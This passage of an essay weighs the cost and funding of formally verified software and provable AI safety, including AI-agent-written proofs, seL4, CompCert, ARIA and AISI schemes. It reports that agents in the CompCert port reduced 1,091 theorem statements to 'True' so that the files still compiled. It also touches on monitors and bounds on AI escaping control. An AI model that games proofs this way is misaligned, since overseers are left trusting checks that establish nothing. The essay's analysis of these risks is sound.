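*CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) started from even more existing work, since it moved the compiler's proofs from Rocq to Lean, another proof assistant. One expert on the team directed AI agents, which completed all 4,908 proof tasks. When 471 tasks remained, the expert stopped the automatic stage and guided the agents more closely. Of the expert's 1,071 messages, nearly 90% were about organising the work and only three gave technical direction.

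The first version of CompCert took 3 person-years over five years, but much of that time went into working out the definition of C, the theorems and the arguments. A port reuses all of these. Wang and colleagues also tested agents on new work, giving them 24 hours of running time to make compiled programs faster while keeping the correctness theorem. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra added three optimisations with proofs to the Lean version. On one set of 29 programs, the compiled code ran in 11.7% less time than code from the original CompCert, though compilation took twice as long. In the Rocq version, the agent added no new verified optimisation and reduced running time by 2.3%. Agents based on two other models added none in either version. Each model had only one run in each version, so chance may explain part of the difference.

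*SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) covers a new program instead of an existing one. Agents wrote a small JavaScript engine and its proof in four weeks. Part of the engine translates JavaScript into machine code while the program runs, and attackers often target this part of a web browser. The engine has about 6,500 lines of C, and the proofs have 485,000 lines of Lean. Ebner, a researcher at Microsoft, typed 182 prompts, of which 68 were some variant of "please continue". The proof shows that the engine never crashes on any input, but not that it computes the right answers. There is reason for some caution about the result, because Ebner had not yet released the code and an agent wrote the report.

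The best direct comparison with human work is on a smaller scale. Experts had taken several months to prove one pass of CertiCoq, a verified compiler for Rocq programs, correct. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) had Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, do the same for a closely related pass in about 96 hours. She wrote none of the proof, but the agent had the experts' proof as a template.

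Other reports point the same way:

- Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had agents write and verify security software, including encryption. Supervising them cost 20 to 40 times less than comparable verification by hand, but the prover missed some defects that tests or people had to find.
- *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026) describes an agent that built a simulator for a simple processor, with a verified core, within 30 minutes. The core had only 1,859 lines of Rocq.
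- Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, directed agents for five weeks on a chain of verified parts, from an application through a compiler to a chip design.

All these figures come from the people who directed the agents. Failed attempts are also less likely to be published, as was true of the older verification projects.

Results in pure mathematics are weaker evidence about software, because a textbook or competition has already settled what to prove. *Formal Proof with LLMs* (Kaliszyk, 2026) describes four agents working through part of a topology textbook from 230 definitions and 393 main theorems that people had already stated formally. *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026) describes how researchers wrapped each proof of a competition problem so that the model could not change the problem unnoticed. A kernel has no official problem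 statement to compare against, and its code keeps changing after the proof is finished.

### The work around the proof

People chose the target in all the main projects above, so there is no evidence that AI saves effort on that choice. But AI may reduce the time lost to a bad choice. Losing six weeks would matter much less than the four years Verisoft spent on a system that few people could use.

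Agents write specifications quickly but not reliably. In the CompCert port, the first review found 1,091 theorem statements that agents had reduced to "True", which is trivial to prove. The files still compiled. Checking and repairing the definitions and statements took about 59% of the recorded AI usage, and proving the theorems took about 27%.

Ebner found a related problem in the JavaScript proof's model of the computer. The model left out the possibility that a processor runs out-of-date code after the engine writes new code, so the proof was valid only for a machine that does not exist. An agent based on a different AI model found this error, and another about memory addresses, within minutes of being asked to attack the claim.

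Kaashoek and Zeldovich nearly missed something similar. Their crash-recovery theorem at first assumed the disk was new after every restart, which made the theorem worthless. An agent had noted this assumption in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full. They learned of it only when they asked whether every task was finished.

Agents save effort on intermediate specifications, because a mistake there usually makes the final proof fail. People still need to read the final statement. The xv6 theorem about what appears on the screen depends on the processor model and about 4,600 lines of the project's own definitions.

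The evidence on invariants is mixed, which matters because invariants took more than half of the 11 person-years the seL4 team spent on proofs about the kernel itself. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found agents poor at inventing abstractions and at working out which part of a concurrent kernel controls which data. For the file system, the agents wrote specifications about individual disk blocks, which became too complicated to use. The agents could finish once the researchers made them describe files and directories instead. Three parts of the kernel each took three attempts, and a failing attempt could run for days before the researchers understood the problem well enough to start again.

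Agents did better on compilers. For one of the new CompCert optimisations, the agent worked out on its own how to relate the states of the original program to those of the optimised one. The seL4 team used the same kind of relation for refinement, though each optimisation is a much smaller problem than a kernel.

AI can also save some of the effort of designing code for proof. The JavaScript agents wrote the first engine in under two hours and later changed parts of it to make the proof easier. But the engine is small, and its theorem covers only safety, whereas seL4's 2.2 person-years of design and coding also had to produce a fast, general-purpose kernel. Verifying existing code may save effort too. The xv6 researchers verified an existing kernel with few changes beyond bug fixes, which the PikeOS researchers had found hard to do.

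The clearest saving is in updating proofs when the code changes. The xv6 team updated its proofs for new versions of the kernel 26 times. A typical update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts, and the longest took 12.2 hours. For seL4, redoing the proofs after a small optimisation used to take one person two or three days. But most of the xv6 updates were minor, and none was clearly comparable to the seL4 change that took a person-year. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) uses that change to illustrate how much work updating proofs can take.

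seL4 itself had not reached this point when a project called INSPECTA set out to make its proofs easier to adapt. Even simple changes for a new platform then needed a verification expert, and the proofs covered 5 of the 29 supported platforms, according to the abstracts of the seL4 Summit (2025).

### seL4's 25 person-years recalculated

Suppose a fraction s of seL4's 25 py went into proof writing, and AI removes a fraction r of that work. The effort left is:

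25 × (1 − s × r) person-years

A team of five would have needed five years for the original 25 person-years of work, close to what happened. The table assumes the same team size and uses three values of s, all based on the seL4 team's published figures.

| What counts as proof writing | Effort | s | Left if AI removes 50% | Left if AI removes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel-specific proofs without the invariants | 4.6 py | 18% | 22.7 py, 4.5 years | 20.9 py, 4.2 years |
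| All kernel-specific proofs | 11 py | 44% | 19.5 py, 3.9 years | 15.1 py, 3.0 years |
| All kernel-specific proofs, tools and libraries | 20 py | 80% | 15.0 py, 3.0 years | 7.0 py, 1.4 years |

The invariants took about 6.4 person-years, but nobody recorded how that time was split between finding and proving them. If most of it went into finding them, the top row is more accurate, and even an AI that wrote every proof would save less than a year.

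The xv6 project supports the bottom row's estimate of 7 py, because its 102 days included building a new proof framework. It took far less than 7 py, partly because the researchers did not have to write a kernel. But its trouble with abstractions suggests that AI would save less than the bottom row assumes. A new kernel like seL4, with a new specification, might therefore take between 7 and 15 py if AI removed 90% of the proof writing. At $200,000 a person-year, that is $1.4 million to $3 million, compared with $5 million for the original 25 py.

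Calendar time could fall less than effort, because a team often has to see one design fail before it can choose the next. A three-year grant would also leave little spare time if the project ran as late as the first proof did.

### Is a project grant enough now?

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to make formal verification mainstream, because the main obstacles have been the labour and PhD-level training that proofs require. Ebner thinks people could now plausibly verify full-scale browser engines. The 2026 projects are good evidence for both views. One of them, a kernel, took less than four months, so a project several times harder would still fit within an ordinary grant.

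Sceptics reply that writing the proof was never the slow part. Kaashoek and Zeldovich partly agree, saying that revising specifications took them longest. In *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, Sison describes two open specification problems in seL4. The proof that programs cannot leak secrets through timing depends on a new agreement about what the hardware guarantees, and programs that run on seL4 lack a suitable formal description of the kernel's calls. A faster prover doesn't settle what either should contain. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* adds that formal code can be as sloppy as any other code, and the 1,091 empty theorems support that.

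AI-written proofs have shortened the years of funding needed to repeat, extend and maintain work whose design people already understand, and much of seL4's cost after 2009 was for work of this kind. They have not done so for original research, where a team does not yet know which properties will hold or how to state them.

The short projects also depended on experts who already had jobs. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* says Claude Code still needed a proof engineer as "project manager". Kaashoek and Zeldovich work at MIT and Ebner at Microsoft, so their employers had probably been paying for that expertise for years. A researcher with a permanent post like Leroy's might now be able to finish a small verified system before applying for a grant.

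AI has not been shown to shorten the wait for customers. In the seL4 Summit (2026) abstracts, Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10 says that AI is rapidly lowering the barrier to entry, but that wider use depends far more on meeting customers' needs than on stronger proofs. A panel description from the same event describes a deadlock in which nobody invests until there is a market, no market forms until regulators require proofs, and regulators wait for the technology to mature. Cheaper upkeep would have made CompCert's 18-year wait for certification credit less expensive, but not necessarily shorter.

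## What funding would long-horizon provable AI safety work need?

Long-horizon work would need funding that pays a small core of people for longer than any one project lasts, keeps a reserve for the gaps between projects, and covers the upkeep of finished proofs. The main British schemes open to this work in 2026 paid for projects of 4 to 24 months. That can be long enough for verified software, now that AI systems write many of the proofs. But it is probably too short for proofs about how an AI system behaves, because researchers have not yet agreed on what such a proof should establish.

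### From proved software to bounds on behaviour

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, uses the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification, as far as the world model is accurate.

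Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with critical infrastructure, which already has to meet high safety standards. They argue that developers of AI systems above some level of risk or capability should have to show that those systems are safe. They also think that systems with such guarantees could compete with systems without them.

The work closest to seL4 is verified software around an AI system. For example, a verified isolation layer could stop one customer of an AI service from reading another's prompts, or stop an intruder from copying the model. The proof doesn't need to describe the AI system's behaviour, because the layer has to work whatever the system does. seL4's proof treats user programs the same way.

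A proof about an AI system that controls something physical, such as a power grid, needs a model of the grid as well. Random events affect a grid, so the proof can usually give only a probability. Nora Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, the main British programme in this field. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, gives as an example a limit on the chance of harm compared with doing nothing. For some small number ε, the limit could take this form:

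P(harm if the AI system acts) ≤ P(harm if nobody acts) + ε

Researchers prove limits like this with certificates, which are mathematical objects that are hard to find but much easier to check. Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a reservoir, and the dam overflows if the water rises 10 cm above its starting level. In the model, the level rises by 1 cm each minute with probability 1/3 and falls by 1 cm with probability 2/3. Let x be the current height above the starting level, and let V(x) = 2^(x−10). V is never negative, and it equals 1 when the dam overflows. Its average value a minute later is the same as its value now:

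1/3 × V(x+1) + 2/3 × V(x−1) = 2/3 × V(x) + 1/3 × V(x) = V(x)

A standard theorem then implies that the chance of the dam ever overflowing is at most the starting value of V, which is 2^(−10), or about 0.1%. Checking V is enough, without simulating the reservoir. Real systems are too complicated to write V by hand, so researchers train a neural network to find it and use a small trusted program to check it.

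The most ambitious goal is a limit on the harm a general-purpose AI system could do while acting freely in the world. That would need a world model covering people, companies and computer networks, and no such model exists.

### Can anyone specify "safe"?

A kernel's specification describes what happens to memory, threads and messages, all of which the kernel's designers defined themselves, but "safe" has no such definition. In a talk published as *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the three-part scheme only moves the problem, because its advocates still have to convince people that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather researchers spent their time on threat modelling, which means working out directly what could go wrong.

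In the reservoir example, if the water really rises with probability 0.4 instead of 1/3, the chance of an overflow is (0.4/0.6)^10, or about 1.7%, which is almost 18 times the proved limit. If it rises half the time, an overflow is certain sooner or later. The proof contains no mistake in either case, but the probability it assumes is wrong.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson says engineers have known the practical limits of verification for decades, and he is puzzled that leading advocates of its use in AI safety have mostly dismissed them. He recommends extreme scepticism about claims that strong guarantees against major AI threats are possible in the near term. Some critics argue that a weak guarantee might cost nearly as much as a strong one, because proving even a 50% chance that an AI system cannot escape human control would already require a detailed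 model of both the system and the world.

In reply, the advocates in Ammann's programme want models that can represent ignorance as well as chance, so that a proof could cover every probability of rising water between, say, 0.3 and 0.45. The proved limit would be weaker but would better reflect what is known. They also plan monitors that compare a running system with its model. In the reservoir, a monitor would detect within a day that the water was rising in 40% of minutes instead of 33%, and a simple backup controller could take over. A monitor helps much less if the first sign of a wrong model is the harm itself.

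Advocates also accept that people have to choose and check specifications. Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, people will increasingly need to trust only the specifications and the assumptions around them. Part of her programme therefore develops tools that show reviewers hidden assumptions and unusual cases. Another part studies how the people affected could help decide how much risk is acceptable.

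*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the 2024 paper's authors, answers Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson. In the discussion below that post, a reader thought most of the agenda was too immature to be useful in time, but that AI could soon help with software security. That distinction is sensible, because the doubt about specifications is close to decisive for general-purpose AI at present, weaker for a power grid, which engineers already model, and weakest for software.

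A funder can therefore set a deadline for a verified isolation layer. For proofs about AI behaviour, it would do better to pay a few people to find out which statements are worth proving, and hold back larger sums until they have an answer.

### Who was paying at the end of 2026?

Safeguarded AI is a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public agency that funds ambitious research. ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, once managed HACMS. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027, so the budget averages about £17 million a year.

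Dalrymple, its first director, planned to show that AI systems could work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy and clinical trials. He hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should reach users only through a verified "gatekeeper". ARIA set aside £18 million for a new non-profit to develop the machine-learning side, with strict governance and security requirements. It expected the non-profit's work to run from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027.

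ARIA cancelled that award in late 2025 because AI had advanced faster than it expected and developers had released powerful models without any gatekeeper. Ordinary commercial models also looked good enough to use the programme's tools, so ARIA moved the £18 million into the tools. It then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity its main application. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann replaced him.

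ARIA was probably right to make the change, given what it had learned. It kept its existing contracts, and the first-round projects on physical systems continued to their scheduled end. But ARIA had paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals for the award it cancelled. A team that had planned its next two years around the award would have had to look for funding again.

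In May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million for verified security software. In its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), ARIA planned to fund three to six teams of two to four people, with about £2.5–3.5 million per team. Projects last 10 to 15 months and run in eight-week cycles. A team builds and verifies for six weeks, an independent red team attacks the result for a week, and the team then agrees a new target with ARIA. Teams may spend up to about £200,000 a cycle on computing. Spending that much for seven cycles would come to £1.4 million, roughly half of a typical budget.

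By October ARIA was funding eight projects, on subjects from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. In December it was still accepting proposals in quarterly batches, but it warned that some batches might get no awards.

The UK AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the government, has a wider fund for research on keeping AI systems under control. According to *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the institute recommended project lengths of 4 to 6 months for work it funds directly and 6 to 24 months for the scheme in general.

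It normally pays monthly in arrears, after a team has reported on its milestones, and makes advance payments only in exceptional cases, as it explains in *How to apply*. One question from applicants was about recruitment. Projects had to start within two weeks of the funding decision, so any time spent hiring a researcher would leave less time for the project.

| Scheme | Per project | Length | Main conditions |
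|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA, cybersecurity | £2.5–3.5 million | 10–15 months | terms fixed, new target every eight weeks, proofs published |
| ARIA, Scaling Trust | £100,000–3 million | 6–18 months | |
| Alignment Project | £50,000–1 million | 6–24 months, or 4–6 if the institute funds it directly | normally paid in arrears, terms fixed for the institute's own grants |
| Challenge Fund | £50,000–200,000 | | normally paid in arrears |

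Scaling Trust is a related ARIA programme. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists formal AI security among the programme's subjects and three larger research centres among the teams it planned to fund. The Challenge Fund, described in the institute's *Grants*, is a smaller scheme for AI security research.

Each of these projects lasts less than half of the 51 months that the main work on the seL4 proof took. The timing of funding rounds is also hard to predict. In spring 2026, the institute said in *Our priority research areas* that it expected to reopen the Alignment Project that summer. By August it said another such round in 2026 was unlikely.

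The British government announced another £120 million for the institute in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. It is uncertain how much will go to outside researchers, since the institute also has to pay for its own staff and tests. *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the trade association techUK, puts the whole AI security package at over £415 million, but £295 million of that is for biosecurity and cyber defence.

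The Alignment Project's backers also include philanthropic funds (Schmidt Sciences, Renaissance Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund) and AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business). OpenAI gave £5.6 million, according to a government announcement republished by the listing site Granted AI. A shared fund puts some distance between a company and research that might restrict its products, but the distance is limited because each backer may score applications by its own criteria.

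In the United States, DARPA's PROVERS and capstone programmes support verified software, but their stated aims concern engineering tools and military systems, not the behaviour of AI. Germany's Cyberagentur comes closest to seL4's timescale, with four years of funding and plans for a follow-up.

### Which money suits which stage?

Each form of funding has suited some stages of a proof better than others:

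| Form | First proof | First use | Upkeep | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block grant | good, if managers back the team | weak | possible | new managers prefer other work |
| Permanent post | good for one or two people | weak | good while they stay | the leader leaves |
| Fixed-term programme | risky | good | stops at the end date | the next contract comes too late |
| Commercial licence | none | good, once customers exist | good for features customers use | customers don't want new theorems |
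| Non-profit institute | good, with patient donors | possible | good, with a reserve | a main donor leaves |

The first four rows follow the histories of NICTA, Inria, HACMS and AbsInt. The last row is mostly an inference, since no institute of this kind produced a proof like seL4's or CompCert's. A non-profit can keep a reserve and doesn't have to change course when a parent organisation changes strategy, but it has no parent to rescue it the way UNSW rescued the seL4 group. ARIA's cancelled award shows the risk of founding an institute on one funder's promise, since the institute would have lost its money before it had properly begun.

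AI-written proofs have probably made permanent posts more useful than they were in 2005. If two people directing AI agents can now verify a small kernel in months, two permanent posts may be enough for the first stage of some projects. At Ganssle's figure of $200,000 per person-year, two people cost $4 million over ten years, excluding computing, which is the same as a group of 20 for one year.

Groups working on proofs about AI behaviour can't yet rely on licence income, because there is no product to license and no market for one. That could change if a law required developers to show that their most capable systems were safe, as Dalrymple and colleagues propose, because developers would then have a reason to buy tools and certificates.

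### A reserve for twenty people

Suppose a group has 20 staff, about as many as the seL4 group had when CSIRO closed it. Each costs $200,000 a year. Six have permanent posts, and two large contracts pay for the other 14. Both contracts end in the same month, and the next funding arrives 12 to 18 months later.

The reserve should cover the cost of all unfunded staff for the length of the gap. For 14 people at $200,000 a year each, that is $2.8 million for a 12-month gap and $4.2 million for an 18-month gap. If the group had no permanent posts, it would be $4 million and $6 million. The reserve can leave out computing, because the group can stop most of it until the new money comes.

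| Reserve | Staff lost, 12-month gap | Staff lost, 18-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| none | 14 | 14 |
| $1.4 million | 7 | 10 |
| $2.8 million | 0 | 5 |
| $4.2 million | 0 | 0 |

The table assumes that the group knows how long the gap will be and keeps only the people it can pay until the end. A group that guesses 12 months and waits 18 would spend $2.8 million and then lose all 14 people anyway. It would be safer to assume the longer gap, or to pay everyone for six months and then decide again based on how its applications are going.

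Losing the staff is also expensive. If 14 replacements each needed a year's training, as one of the seL4 group's programmers did, the group would pay $2.8 million for 14 person-years of training. A 12-month reserve costs the same and pays trained staff who can keep working. AI tools may shorten the training, but they are less likely to help someone learn which properties are worth proving.

A group that lives on short grants can't build a useful reserve from them. To save for a gap, it has to set aside a share of its contract income equal to the length of the gap divided by the length of the contracts. With 4.5-year contracts, the length of HACMS, a 12-month reserve takes 22% of the income and an 18-month one takes 33%. With a 15-month contract, a 12-month reserve would take 80%. A group on short grants therefore needs the money to come from its host, a donor or a funder that pays for the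 institution as a whole.

Payment in arrears adds to the problem, because if both contracts paid a month late, the group would need another $233,000 to pay its 14 people on time. A university can usually lend the group that much, but a new non-profit may struggle to.

### Terms worth asking for

A group has little room to negotiate with funders. ARIA discusses activities, milestones and budgets with the teams it selects but won't negotiate the funding terms, and the institute's own grant agreement is also fixed. Other backers of the Alignment Project may use different terms. So a group should put its most important protections into its agreement with its host before it brings in any money.

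The first protection is a written agreement with the host on how much the group may keep in reserve and who can spend it. The agreement should survive a merger. The seL4 group had savings but lost control of them when it joined CSIRO. An AI safety group could make this easier for the host to accept by capping the reserve, for example at 18 months of salaries for staff without permanent posts, and giving the host anything above the cap.

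A grant should also be able to move with the people who do the work. If the host closes the group or declines a grant, it should have to offer the remaining money and equipment to the group's new employer, subject to the funder's approval. A right of first refusal, like the one CSIRO held, is reasonable only if the host must decide quickly and release whatever it refuses. The agreement should also specify who pays staff whom a partner hires for the group.

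Ownership is easier to settle before there is anything to sell. ARIA's terms are a reasonable model. The team owns the software it builds but must publish the specifications and proofs, which would have prevented anything like NICTA's exclusive licence on the seL4 proof. However, if a team has taken no steps towards deployment or sale within 12 months of the project's end, ARIA may reassign the commercial rights or require the team to open the code. Sales can take much longer than that. CompCert's first commercial licence came six years after its first public release, so a team with a slow market should agree with the funder at the start what counts as a step.

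Upkeep needs its own line in the budget, if only to make the funder decide whether it wants the proof to last. ARIA expects other people to build the most important applications of its tools after the programme ends, but in May 2026 Ammann still listed maintenance among the open questions. Two people maintaining the proof for five years would cost $2 million, adding about 11% to the $18 million cost of a group of 20 working for 4.5 years. That estimate may be too high if AI agents make most repairs cheap, or too low if a change in processors breaks central assumptions.

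### What if powerful AI arrives first?

A ten-year project is a poor investment if AI systems transform the world in five. ARIA's experience supports this worry, since its plan for a gatekeeper went out of date less than two years after the agency published the original thesis. Some sceptics say that verification will work at scale only once AI systems are so capable that the plan no longer matters.

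The case for long projects depends heavily on the speed of progress. Suppose that each year events have a chance h of making a project's result useless. A result that takes n years then keeps, on average, (1−h)^n of its value. If h is 10%, a two-year project keeps 81% and a ten-year project keeps 35%, so the longer project's result has to be worth 2.3 times as much to match the shorter one's. If h is 20%, it has to be worth six times as much. Nobody can measure h, but people who put it near 20% should fund very few ten-year projects.

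Funders can support a team for ten years, however, without committing it to a ten-year project. With secure pay, the team can choose one-year targets and change them as AI improves. ARIA similarly asks its security teams for an early target that is useful by itself and prepares them for a harder one. For example, a team could first verify the program that checks proofs, then a layer that isolates an AI agent, and then try to prove a limit on what the agent can do with its access. If AI advances make the last step obsolete, the first two still provide some protection.

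Faster AI also makes work on specifications more urgent. If agents can produce proofs in days, the supply of good specifications becomes the limit, and people need years of practice to write and judge them. The objection still applies to large teams of people writing proofs by hand, because a funder that started one in 2026 would probably be paying for work that AI systems will soon do more cheaply.

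### Can long funding shelter weak work?

Long-term funding can support unproductive work, as the ten-year PSOS project showed. Specialists who depend on each other's good opinion may also be slow to say that their field has stopped producing results. The risk is greater for work on AI behaviour, because an elegant theorem about an unrealistic model can look like progress for a long time.

Staged reviews would catch some of this:

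| What reviewers check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders run the proof checker on the full proof | gaps and hidden assumptions | a theorem that says almost nothing |
| The number of unproved statements over a year | a stalled project | a temporary rise after a useful discovery |
| A red team attacks the software | errors outside the proof | attacks nobody tried |
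| The team repairs its proof after a change that reviewers choose | a proof too fragile to maintain | whether anyone wants the software |
| Outsiders predict, from the specification alone, what the system will allow | a specification that people misread | harms that nobody thought of |

The last two checks are less common than the others but probably more useful for AI safety. A team that has written a vague specification, or let its agents reduce hard statements to trivial ones, would struggle to pass the last one. Reviewers could also ask an AI model from a different developer to look for flaws in the specification, which is cheap and has already exposed errors in one of the 2026 proofs.

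Reviewers cannot measure whether a world model is right about events that have never happened. They also cannot tell much about eventual value from an early review, since in the study of American life scientists the benefit of flexible funding took more than three years to appear. Early reviewers should ask narrower questions, such as whether the team has stated one theorem that outsiders accept as meaningful, and whether it has abandoned an approach that failed.

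Funders could start small and commit more as results come in. Three people could spend a year, at a cost of about $600,000, trying to prove one limit for one small system that engineers already have a trusted model of. A good result might justify five years of funding for a core of five or six people, with a review after the third year. ARIA's eight-week cycle suits software with a clear target, but it would fit this stage poorly because a researcher trying to define a new property may have nothing to show for months.

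A funder could choose half the review panel from the team's own list of experts and half from outside it, including someone who would have to rely on the result, such as a grid engineer or a security officer. Inria chooses every expert from the team's list. If the team fails the review, a year of reduced pay would give its members time to finish what is worth keeping and look for other jobs. Without that, they have a strong reason to hide bad news until the review is over.
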